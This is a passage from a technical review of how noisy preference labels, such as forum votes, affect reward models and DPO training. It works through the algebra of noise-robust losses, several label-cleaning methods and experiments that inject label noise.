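| Mathematics, votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Mathematics, accepted answers | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
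| Mathematics, bounties | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |

Across all seven fields, written criteria captured a smaller share of what the full model could predict for community votes than for any other kind of preference. They captured the largest share for choices by expert curators, a category that includes bounties. The gap between the written criteria and the full model also tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment.

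Mathematics Stack Exchange fits this pattern, but Stack Overflow does not. On Stack Overflow, criteria captured equal shares of the votes and the bounties, and a share of the acceptances that was four percentage points lower. That difference is too small to show that acceptances are harder to describe.

The general finding also covers academic citations and follower numbers, which Spangher and colleagues count as community votes. Criteria captured only 58% of the citation signal. For actual votes, the share ranged from 57% for short stories on Reddit to 92% on Stack Overflow. People may find it easier to say why they like a programming answer than why they like a story.

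### Removing misleading clues

A full model can predict preferences well from clues unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues therefore tested each feature that seemed to predict preferences. In one test, they shuffled the words of a text. If a feature meant to measure the clarity of an argument still predicts the label after shuffling, it must be measuring something simpler, such as vocabulary or length. In another, they compared only texts that matched on a suspect property, such as length, and checked whether the feature still predicted preferences. Finally, they had a language model judge whether the feature measured the quality of the work or only the circumstances in which someone posted or collected it.

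They dealt with misleading features in three ways. If a feature appeared in more than 60% of the texts, they compared only texts that shared it. They deleted text such as signatures and web addresses. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score the misleading features could predict, and subtracted that part.

An answer's score can also reflect the question rather than the quality of the answer. Some questions attract more voters, so even an ordinary answer to one of them can get a high score. In an early version of the mathematics data, a simple classifier given only the questions distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring answers with an AUC of 0.65. After Spangher and colleagues rebalanced the data, the AUC fell to 0.47, about the level of chance. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

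On Mathematics Stack Exchange, they identified 36 misleading variables, led by the answer's position. For the full model trained on text alone, without the criteria scores, subtracting the influence of these variables reduced the AUC from 0.654 to 0.578 for votes and from 0.644 to 0.579 for acceptances. This removed about half of the model's lead over guessing in each case. They repeated the subtraction with shuffled variables to check how much of the drop came from the procedure itself. The procedure accounted for about a quarter of the drop for acceptances and none of it for votes. They did not report this analysis for Stack Overflow, so the table's figures for that site could still include some of this bias.

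### Noise or judgment

Two parts of the vote signal remain unexplained. The first is what the full model fails to predict. On Stack Overflow, the model ranks a high-scoring answer below a low-scoring one 27% of the time. Some of these errors must come from chance, as in the Poisson example, and others from differences in personal taste. A stronger model might predict some of these votes correctly, so 27% is not an estimate of the noise rate.

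The other part is the gap between the written criteria and the full model. The gap can't be purely random, because the full model also predicts the labels of answers it did not see in training. It could reflect a real judgment that voters share but can't easily describe, or a shared bias.

Spangher and colleagues give several reasons to think that the gap involves judgment. They tried more criteria, better wording and more capable language models as judges, but none of these closed the gap. Two people also read texts from several fields that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria. They often found clear writing, a surprising turn or an original idea, which are easy to recognize but hard to define in a rule. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.

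The mathematics data gives reasons for doubt. After the effect of position was subtracted, the full model scored lower than the written criteria, so that test provides no evidence of a hidden judgment. Spangher and colleagues consider the test uninformative because good answers may also tend to come early, in which case the subtraction would remove some real quality. The texts also contained words such as "edit" and "added", which writers had inserted after people voted. If writers revise popular answers more often, the model could recognize popularity from the revisions.

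Even when users agree on an answer, they may not be judging its correctness. On the mathematics site, programs that tried to check correctness predicted acceptance with an AUC of no more than 0.55. The most predictive written criteria, which included a brief and clear argument, reached about 0.65. Informal mathematics is hard for a program to check, so the low AUC may reflect the programs' errors rather than how askers choose answers. But a trainer who wants correct answers can't assume that a model that predicts acceptance well has learned to recognize them.

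When the two models picked different answers to the same mathematics question, the asker had accepted the full model's choice 1.4 times as often as the other model's. The full model therefore better predicts which answers askers accept, but this doesn't show whether askers' choices reflect judgment or bias. Askers also favor answers near the top of the page, and a model that had learned to imitate that habit would match their choices more often. A better test would use choices made from randomly ordered lists, like those of the paid workers who judged answers about English.

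## What theory predicts about training on noisy preferences

Vote scores combine judgment, chance and habits such as favoring answers near the top of the page. The harm a wrong label does depends on which of these produced it. Random errors mostly make a reward model less confident, while errors that follow a pattern can make it rank answers in the wrong order. Both results can be derived algebraically from the Bradley–Terry model.

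### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose that answer A deserves a score that is Δ higher than answer B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a sound judge prefers A with probability σ(Δ). Chance then reverses a share ε of the labels. The record favors A if the judge preferred A and the label survived, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped:

P(record favors A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε.

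With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the judge prefers A 73.1% of the time, but A is the recorded preference only 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.2 = 63.9% of the time.

Ordinary training fits the gap d that makes the recorded labels most probable. If a share q of the labels favors A, the average Bradley–Terry loss is qℓ(d) + (1 − q)ℓ(−d), where ℓ(d) = −log σ(d). The slope of this average is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q. Here q is 0.639, so d = log(0.639 / 0.361), or about 0.57. The model still ranks A above B, but the gap it learns is little more than half the true gap.

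Large gaps shrink even more. Flips keep A's share of the labels below 80% however good A is, and an 80% share corresponds to a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. A true gap of 5 is therefore estimated as 1.36.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so this shrinkage does not affect it. Reinforcement learning also uses their size. Its usual objective includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's probability under that model by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the answer's score. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 between the scores of A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4, but a gap of 0.57 multiplies them by only 3.1. A developer could lower β to compensate, but no single β would restore every gap, because the large ones have shrunk proportionally more.

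### Adjusting the loss

If the developer has an estimate of ε, the loss can take it into account. Let d now be the model's gap in favor of whichever answer the label prefers. Label smoothing replaces ℓ(d) with

(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d).

Label smoothing, which treats each label as only probably right, shrinks the learned gap further. The labels already contain 20% flips, and smoothing mixes in another 20%. The model then fits a share of 0.6 × 0.639 + 0.2 = 58.3%, which gives a gap of about 0.34.

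The unbiased correction subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

L(d) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, take a pair in which the judge preferred A, and let d be the model's gap in favor of A. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, which gives a loss of L(d), and reversed with probability ε, which gives L(−d). In the average of the two, the ℓ(−d) terms cancel:

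(1 − ε)L(d) + εL(−d) = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(d) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(d).

Over many pairs, the corrected loss therefore averages to the loss clean labels would give. For example, if the model's gap is 1 and ε is 0.2, a correct label gives a corrected loss of −0.02 and a wrong one gives 1.65. Weighted 80 to 20, these average 0.31, which is ℓ(1). The best gap in the running example is 1 again.

Since ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, label smoothing equals ℓ(d) + εd, which adds a penalty for confidence. The unbiased correction equals ℓ(d) − εd / (1 − 2ε), which adds a bonus for confidence instead.

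The bonus has to be the right size. If the true ε is 0.2 and the developer guesses 0.1, the learned gap is 0.72 instead of 1. A guess of 0.3 gives a gap of 1.71. Any guess above 0.361, the share of labels that favor B, leaves the corrected loss with no minimum, so training widens the gap without limit.

The correction also makes training less stable. Random flips add a variance of ε(1 − ε)d² to the ordinary loss on a pair, and the correction multiplies this by 1 / (1 − 2ε)². This factor is 2.8 when ε is 0.2, 25 when it is 0.4 and 100 when it is 0.45.

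A large model can also memorize individual pairs, and then averaging over many pairs no longer protects it from wrong labels. On a single pair, the corrected loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the label, even if the label is wrong. With label smoothing, the loss on a pair is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 when ε is 0.2, and rises if the gap grows further. This may help explain why developers use smoothing even though it moves the average gap in the wrong direction.

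### The same losses in DPO

DPO computes its gap from the language model's own probabilities, so both adjustments apply to DPO once that gap replaces d. Eric Mitchell proposed the smoothed version in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) showed that conservative DPO is biased and proposed robust DPO, which uses the unbiased correction.

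They derive the smoothed loss as an upper bound on −log[(1 − 2ε)σ(d) + ε], which includes label flips in the model's predicted probability of the label. With enough data, this likelihood correction also recovers a gap of 1, although its average differs from the clean loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on this correction.

The Python thread shows how the four losses treat a wrong label. In that thread, the reward model scored the correct answer, B, two points above A. The table shows how strongly each label affects that gap when ε is 0.2. The net column assumes B is always the right choice and 80% of the labels favor it.

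| Loss | Pull of a right label | Pull of a wrong label | Net pull toward B | Gap learned when the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 | 0.34 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Likelihood correction | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1 |

Under the ordinary loss, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones and reduce the model's confidence in a correct preference. The unbiased correction strengthens the pull of both wrong and right labels, leaving a net pull of 0.12, exactly what clean labels would give. The likelihood correction instead gives little weight to labels that contradict a confident model. This helps when the model is right, but when it is confidently wrong, the labels that could correct it have little effect.

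Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how much data robust DPO needs. The average reward of its answers falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows at most in proportion to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(k/n),

where k is the number of parameters in training and n the number of pairs. Reaching the same quality as with clean labels therefore takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at a noise rate of 20%.

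The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that training changes only the last layer of the model. It also assumes that the pairs come from the fine-tuned model itself and cover a wide enough range of its answers. If training changes the whole network, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error in the learned parameters has an extra term that more data does not remove.

The user of robust DPO has to choose ε, the flip probability. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for part of an open-source training library, lists robust DPO as an option and allows any value from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest cross-validation: trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out pairs. If the held-out labels are also forum votes, cross-validation will favor a model that has learned the voters' shared biases.

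Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for suspicious labels, on several datasets. It flagged 47.8% of 355,456 examples from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is drawn from Reddit, compared with 3.6% of those from HelpSteer, whose labels come from people recruited to rate answers. If 47.8% were the true noise rate, robust DPO would need about 500 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels. The figure may well be too high, because Pan and colleagues model each answer's quality separately, while a label in the Reddit data records only that one comment beat another. A flagged label may therefore still be a fair comparison.

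### Errors that take sides

Now suppose that A is worse than B, with a true gap of −0.5, but that A appeared first. Early posting adds 1.5 to the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], that the votes favor A. Log-odds are on the same scale as the score gap, so the recorded gap is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. The votes therefore favor A in 73% of such pairs, and the model learns that A is better. A sound judge would favor A in only 38%.

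More data makes this outcome more certain. With 101 independent pairs of this kind, the chance that most of the labels favor B is less than one in a million. If 20% random noise were the only problem, most of the 101 labels would favor the wrong answer about 7% of the time, and with 1,001 pairs this would almost never happen.

Correcting for a single ε makes matters worse. The unbiased correction widens gaps to undo the shrinking caused by random flips, so with ε set to 0.2 it widens the wrong gap from 1 to 2.04. An ε above one half would reverse this pair, but it would also reverse every other pair. In threads where the better answer came first, the same early advantage turns a true gap of 0.5 into 2, so the correction should shrink the gap without reversing it.

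One remedy is to put the advantage into the model. When A is the earlier answer, the developer can assume that

P(record favors A) = σ(r_A − r_B + b),

and subtract b instead of adding it when A is the later one. Training estimates b along with the scores, and the finished reward model leaves it out. With b = 1.5, the recorded gap of 1 becomes −0.5, as it should.

This works only if the data can separate b from quality. If better answerers tend to reply sooner, the estimate of b includes some of the effect of their skill. Showing answers in random order avoids the problem for position on the page, but Stack Exchange randomized only the order of tied answers.

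*CausalRM* (2026) takes a related approach to voluntary feedback. Its loss corrects for wrong labels and also weights each piece of feedback according to its propensity, the probability that a user would respond to that answer. Suppose 90% of visitors read the top answer and 18 of them upvote it, while 30% read the next answer and 12 upvote it. Dividing the votes by the share of visitors who read each answer gives 20 and 40, so the second answer scores higher. Stack Exchange's data dump gives a view count for each question but not for each answer, so a developer would have to estimate these shares. Small errors in these estimates matter most for answers that few people read, because their votes get the largest weights.

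The other remedy is to compare the votes with a clean reference set. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of pairs. Suppose that experts who could not see scores or dates preferred the earlier answer in 55% of a sample of pairs. The difference in log-odds, about 0.5, would be a rough estimate of b, and correcting for it would preserve the real advantage of early answers.

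### Noise that varies from one answer to the next

Using a single b still means assuming that early posting helps every answer equally. In practice, errors probably depend on the subject, the number of voters and how easy a mistake is to spot.

Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair its own probability of having a flipped label. A small model predicts this probability from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the gap between their scores. Training alternates between this small model and the language model. A pair has no effect when its predicted flip probability is exactly one half, and training treats its label as reversed when the probability is higher.

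The method does not fit the early-posting example well. Xu and colleagues designed the features to stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the flip model can learn that errors are common when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that the errors favor the shorter answer. Adding the time between the answers as another such feature would not show which was posted first.

The theory is also partly circular. The language model learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, but the proof that the flip model converges assumes that the language model already predicts the right preferences. The method trains the flip model early, before the language model starts to memorize wrong labels, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

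There is a deeper reason for the circularity. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, study feedback on single answers, such as likes, with separate error rates in each direction. For an answer x, μ(x) is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν(x) is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Then

P(labelled good) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν.

Suppose that 70% of answers of a certain kind are labeled good. It may be that 70% are good and there is no noise, that all are good but 30% are mislabeled as bad (μ = 0.3), or that half are good and the only errors are the 40% of bad answers mislabeled as good (ν = 0.4). All three explanations predict the same share of good labels, so we can't tell which is right from noisy labels alone, however many we collect.

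A noise rate is easier to estimate when every example shares it. If even the most obvious winners receive only 80% of the labels, the noise rate ε is probably about 0.2. When the rates can differ freely between examples, evidence about one example's rate doesn't help estimate another's, so Pan and colleagues assume that the developer has a clean reference set.

If the rates are known, the correction works as before. CleanRM replaces the loss for a good label, ℓ₁, and the loss for a bad label, ℓ₀, with

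[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν) and [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

Pan and colleagues prove that these average out to the clean loss for every answer if μ + ν is below 1. When μ = ν = ε, these reduce to the earlier formula.

Separate error rates for the two labels can describe errors that favor one answer. In the early-posting example, let a "good" label mean that the earlier answer won. If no "good" labels are flipped (μ = 0) and 57% of "bad" labels are (ν = 0.57), a true preference of 38% is recorded as 73%. No single error rate ε can produce that change. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work, but the algebra is the same for any label with two values.

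### How clean labels calibrate the noise

CleanRM estimates the rates before it trains the reward model. A small network reads the language model's internal representation of each answer and outputs guesses for μ and ν. The method then turns each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a recovered label:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If the guesses are μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a good label becomes 1.17 and a bad one becomes −0.5. These values average out correctly. Truly good answers get a good label 90% of the time, so their average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1. The average for truly bad answers is 0.

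CleanRM then compares the recovered labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. The noisy examples share a total mass of 1 equally, as do the clean examples, and a transport plan moves all the mass from the noisy examples to the clean ones. Moving a unit of mass from one example to another takes work equal to the distance between their texts, as the language model represents them, plus the mismatch between their labels. The discrepancy between the two collections is the smallest total work any plan can achieve.

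Training adjusts the estimates of μ and ν to reduce this cost. The cost has to include text distance, because if only the labels counted, the network could match the overall share of good answers while calling the wrong ones good. Moving mass between unrelated texts adds a lot to the cost, so a noisy example about Python lists has to agree with clean examples about similar code. Once the network has learned the rates, CleanRM holds them constant and trains the reward model on the corrected loss.

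Pan and colleagues also prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but under much stronger assumptions. The recovered labels must come to match the true ones for each kind of text, and every small neighborhood of similar texts must include both good and bad answers. A few hundred clean labels can't cover a site with millions of questions that closely. The proof also relies on the average recovered label, while the algorithm usually has one label per answer, and a recovered label of 1.17 or −0.5 can't exactly match a clean label of 1 or 0. The theory therefore supports the corrected loss better than the estimated rates used in it.

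### Leaving out the labels that don't fit

SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' optimal transport method, needs no clean labels. It compares the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions and sets aside the labels that match them least.

The procedure first represents every answer as a point, using a language model that stays fixed. At each step, the reward model predicts a score for every answer. The cost of matching recorded example i with prediction j is then

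‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z is the representation of the text, r the recorded label and r̂ the prediction. A full transport plan would have to match every label with some prediction, so the model would have to fit the wrong labels too. SelectiveRM moves only a share κ of the mass. The cheapest partial plan leaves out the most expensive examples, and the reward model then trains to reduce the cost of the rest.

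Suppose ten answers recommend `dict.fromkeys` in nearly the same words, and nine have good labels and one has a bad label. The model predicts high scores for all ten. The bad label has no close match, because no text is both similar to that answer and predicted to score low. With κ = 0.9, the plan leaves the bad label out.

The same reasoning fails when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose voters had liked 31 of the 32 nearly identical Stack Overflow answers that switched off certificate checks, and someone who noticed the danger had labeled the other one bad. SelectiveRM would tend to discard that one correct label. It detects disagreement with similar examples, which is a good sign of random noise but not of an error that most voters share.

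Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's error against the true labels. With full transport, the bound is the transport cost plus a term for the average noise rate. With partial transport, the noise term covers only the examples that the transport plan keeps, so the bound is lower if those examples are cleaner. They expect these examples to be much cleaner, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also bounds the error only on the kept examples, and a model could do well on those while failing on the unusual answers that the plan left out.

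The theorem assumes, among other things, that the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two values is never greater than the sum of the losses between each of them and a third value. Squared error, which Pan and colleagues name as a possible loss, violates this. The squared error between 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared errors between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.5. The developer must also choose κ, ideally as the share of labels that are right, so the method still depends on an estimate of the noise rate.

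### Where forum votes break the assumptions

Most of these results assume that each label goes wrong independently. Labels from vote scores can't be independent, because the 45 pairs from a thread with ten answers depend on only ten scores. One answer with a lucky early vote can produce up to nine wrong labels. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and each of the three pairwise labels flips independently with a probability of 0.2, the labels will form a circle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) 16% of the time. Vote scores never produce a circle, because they put all the answers in one order. A formula that treats the 45 pairs as independent will therefore overstate how much information the thread contains.

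The Bradley–Terry model also assumes a fixed gap between two answers, but on a forum the gap depends on the size of the audience. In the earlier example, an answer that attracted 25% more votes on average led in about 63% of untied pairs, a gap of 0.5. If the averages had been 375 and 300 votes instead of 3.75 and 3, it would have led in more than 99%, a gap of about 6. A reward model that receives only the text can't distinguish the two threads, so it learns some mixture of the two gaps. Chance also reverses far fewer labels in the busy thread, so the right ε differs between them.

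Treating votes as feedback on single answers, as CleanRM does with likes, is closer to what voters do. But then the developer must decide how many votes make an answer good, and a score that is high for an answer about a little-used library may be low for one about a popular library.

The guarantee for robust DPO doesn't cover forum answers either, because people wrote them rather than the model in training.

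Clean labels can calibrate the noise only if they don't share the voters' biases. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the earlier answer led even more often in the pairs with the widest vote margins than in pairs overall. Using those wide-margin pairs as the clean reference set could therefore give early answers an even greater advantage than the votes already do.

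## Experiments that inject label noise and test cleaning methods

In theory, random label errors make a reward model less confident but do not change its rankings, given enough data. To test this, researchers take preference pairs they trust, reverse a chosen share of the labels and train on the result. They then know how much noise the data contains, which nobody knows for forum votes. But they must also choose the kind of noise, and most use errors unrelated to how an answer looks.

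### What happens when labels flip

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF holds pairs of chatbot replies that crowd workers compared for the AI company Anthropic, and UltraFeedback holds replies that GPT-4 scored. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher in held-out pairs.

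With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and at least 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models tolerate flipped labels until the share reaches 30% to 40%.

Reporting accuracy as a share of a model's best slightly overstates how well the model holds up, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 90% of that means 63%, a loss of about a third of its lead over guessing. Keeping 79% means about 55%, which is barely better than guessing. On RewardBench, scores also stayed fairly stable up to 30% noise, but on the harder chat and reasoning questions most of the models scored too low from the start for a drop to show.

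The models' confidence changed much more clearly, with the probabilities they gave to preferred answers moving toward 0.5 as the noise increased. This agrees with the theory, under which a model should not predict more than 0.7 when 30% of the labels flip at random. For one 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This drop does not show that the model became better at identifying preferred answers, because a model that always answered "50%" would have no mismatch.

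Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied how noise affects the language model rather than the reward model. They used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labeled the pairs using the reward model's scores, added noise to the labels at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained the language model on them with DPO. They then measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the answer from the model before DPO.

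Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, it made the model slightly worse.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise. In the first, every label had the same chance of flipping. In the second, a flip was more likely when the two answers had similar scores. The third added random errors to the scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about equal harm, so the researchers infer that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three favors a particular sort of answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a habit of voting for quick answers would do more damage than random flips at the same rate, as theory suggests.

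### How far the two results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments over how badly label noise harms the model disappears when their results are compared at the same noise rates. The 30-point drop that Gao and colleagues report in their abstract occurs above 40% noise, and Shen and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in that range. Both found moderate losses below 30%.

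The choice of outcome probably explains some of the rest. The table below applies the formulas from the theory of random flips to a pair with a true gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used. The last column uses the robust DPO guarantee to estimate roughly how many clean pairs would be as useful as 1,000 noisy ones.

| Noise rate | Gap learned | DPO multiplies the odds of the better answer by | Clean pairs worth 1,000 noisy ones |
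|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 4.7 | 640 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 3.1 | 360 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 2.1 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 45% | 0.09 | 1.2 | 10 |

The learned gap favors the better answer in every row. An accuracy test counts even a gap of 0.09 as fully correct, so accuracy barely reflects the damage until there is too little data. A DPO-trained model depends on the size of the gap. At 30% noise it still prefers the better answer, but it has changed much less from the model it started as and wins fewer comparisons against that model.

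The last column may explain why both measures eventually collapse. Raising the noise from 30% to 45% cuts the value of the same data by a factor of 16, and at some point too little information remains to learn even the rankings.

This remains a reconstruction, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Shen and colleagues flipped labels from people and GPT-4, some of which were already wrong. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong, randomly flipping 30% of all labels would bring the noise rate to 40%. Three of the four reward models did lose the largest share of their accuracy on that dataset. Gao and colleagues added noise to labels that were correct by definition, and they used a different training method and a smaller language model. A direct test would train a reward model and a DPO model on the same flipped pairs and report both accuracy and win rate.

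### The 26.3% figure for Reddit

Gao and colleagues compiled a table of noise rates from earlier work to show that noise is common. It is one of the few sources of a noise rate for forum data.

| Who or what chose the preferred answer | Data | Published noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench, a set of chat questions | 19–37% |
| A prompted language model | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| A prompted language model | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
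| A prompted language model | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| A prompted language model | Anthropic's conversations | about 28–30% |
| A prompted language model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| A reward model | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21.3–27% |
| A reward model | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 26.3% |
| A reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |
| A reward model | WebGPT, answers written with web search | 34.8% |

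The 26.3% in the SHP row is the error rate of preferences that came from a reward model, not of Reddit's vote labels. The figure comes from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name and the reward model UltraRM. UltraRM picked the higher-voted comment in 73.7% of SHP pairs, and the calculation treats the votes as the truth, so it counts the other 26.3% as the model's mistakes.

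Assuming that every disagreement is a mistake by the voters is no better. Other reward models in the same comparison disagreed with the votes in 20.0% to 48.4% of pairs, but the votes were the same each time, so their noise rate can't have changed.

Suppose the model is wrong on a share m of pairs, the labels are wrong on a share ε, and the two kinds of error are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

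disagreement = m(1 − ε) + ε(1 − m).

A disagreement rate of 26.3% could mean perfect votes and a model that errs on 26.3% of pairs, the reverse, or error rates of about 16% each. If the errors are independent and the model beats guessing, the noise rate can't exceed 26.3%. But UltraRM trained partly on SHP, so it may have learned to repeat the voters' errors. When both choose the same wrong comment, the pair counts as an agreement. The true noise rate could therefore be above or below 26.3%. A version of UltraRM trained only on GPT-4's scores disagreed with the votes in more pairs (31.6%), either because it hadn't learned the voters' errors or because it was worse at judging Reddit comments.

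Cleanlab's estimate of 47.8% for the same data doesn't establish the noise rate, because it also depends on how well a model predicts the labels. In the same run, Pan and colleagues got 39.0% for HH-RLHF, well above the roughly one quarter of that dataset that a panel of reward models flags as suspicious. Measuring the noise rate on Reddit would require checking a random sample of comment pairs by a method that doesn't depend on votes.

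### How a panel of reward models cleans labels

Gao and colleagues tested the simplest way to clean noisy data, which is to keep only pairs in which one answer is clearly better. An 80% confidence threshold removed more than half of the pairs but still improved results for the two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which affect clear pairs just as often. A 99% threshold left too little data. A practical difficulty is that they measured confidence with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and a developer who had such a model could use it to relabel everything.

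Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, get their confidence estimates from the noisy data itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Train ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different random order each time.
2. For each pair and each model, subtract the score of the rejected answer from the score of the preferred one.
3. Average the ten differences. The result, μ, measures how strongly the panel agrees with the label.
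4. Flip the label, soften it or keep it with a margin, depending on μ.

In HH-RLHF, μ was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even though they had trained on those labels. They had presumably learned a general pattern from the rest of the data that outweighed these examples. In one such pair, with a μ of −5.86, someone asks how to study for a test efficiently. The preferred reply is "That's a tough one", and the rejected reply gives a paragraph of sensible advice.

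Wang and colleagues tested whether μ detects errors by having GPT-4 relabel the held-out pairs, which they sorted by μ into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the group with the lowest μ, 54.4% in the group with μ nearest zero, and 95.6% in the group with the highest μ. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but a trend this strong is hard to explain unless μ is related to label quality.

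They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. On held-out pairs, models trained on the two tenths with the lowest μ did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. After the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, models trained on them did about as well as models trained on normal data. The tenth with the highest μ was not the best to train on alone, because the model quickly memorized it.

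The four treatments use μ differently. *Flipping* reverses the labels of the lowest-scoring pairs, typically the bottom 10%. *Smoothing* applies label smoothing to them instead. An *adaptive margin* changes how large a gap the model has to learn, by replacing the usual loss with

−log σ(d − μ),

where d is the new model's gap in favor of the labeled answer. (The published formula puts μ outside σ, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably what they meant.) If μ is 3, the model has to push the two scores well apart before the loss becomes small. If μ is −2, the label pulls less hard than usual, but still in its original direction.

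The fourth treatment, the *soft label*, combines smoothing with the margin. It sets the target probability for the labeled answer to α = σ(μ) and trains on

−α log σ(d) − (1 − α) log σ(−d).

For the pair about studying, α is about 0.003, which effectively flips the label. When μ is near zero, α is near one half and the model learns to score the two answers about equally.

This loss is lowest at d = μ, so the new model learns to reproduce the panel's average. Swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" reverses the signs of both d and μ and leaves the loss unchanged. Once the panel is trained, the human label on an individual pair therefore has no further effect. This is useful when the panel is right, but the new model also learns any bias that the whole panel shares.

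A later version of the work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), tested the treatments through the reinforcement learning stage with Llama-2-7B. GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting language models with one trained with an ordinary reward model. Each column of the table covers 100 prompts and gives wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Treatment | Avoiding harm | Being helpful | Summaries, familiar type | Summaries, new type |
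|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft label | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Cleaning helped a lot with harmful requests but very little with ordinary ones, which are closer to forum questions. A score of 24 to 16 could easily be due to chance. All four treatments raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of general questions, from 5.82 to between 6.11 and 6.32. Wang and colleagues tested only one model size and note that they had no clean human labels to check against.

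In their training curves, the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the cleaned ones on the original held-out labels, but this advantage disappeared on the labels that GPT-4 had corrected. The ordinary model had learned to predict the noise, which raised its accuracy on the noisy labels. Anyone who tunes a model on held-out votes therefore risks choosing one that fits the noise.

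### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

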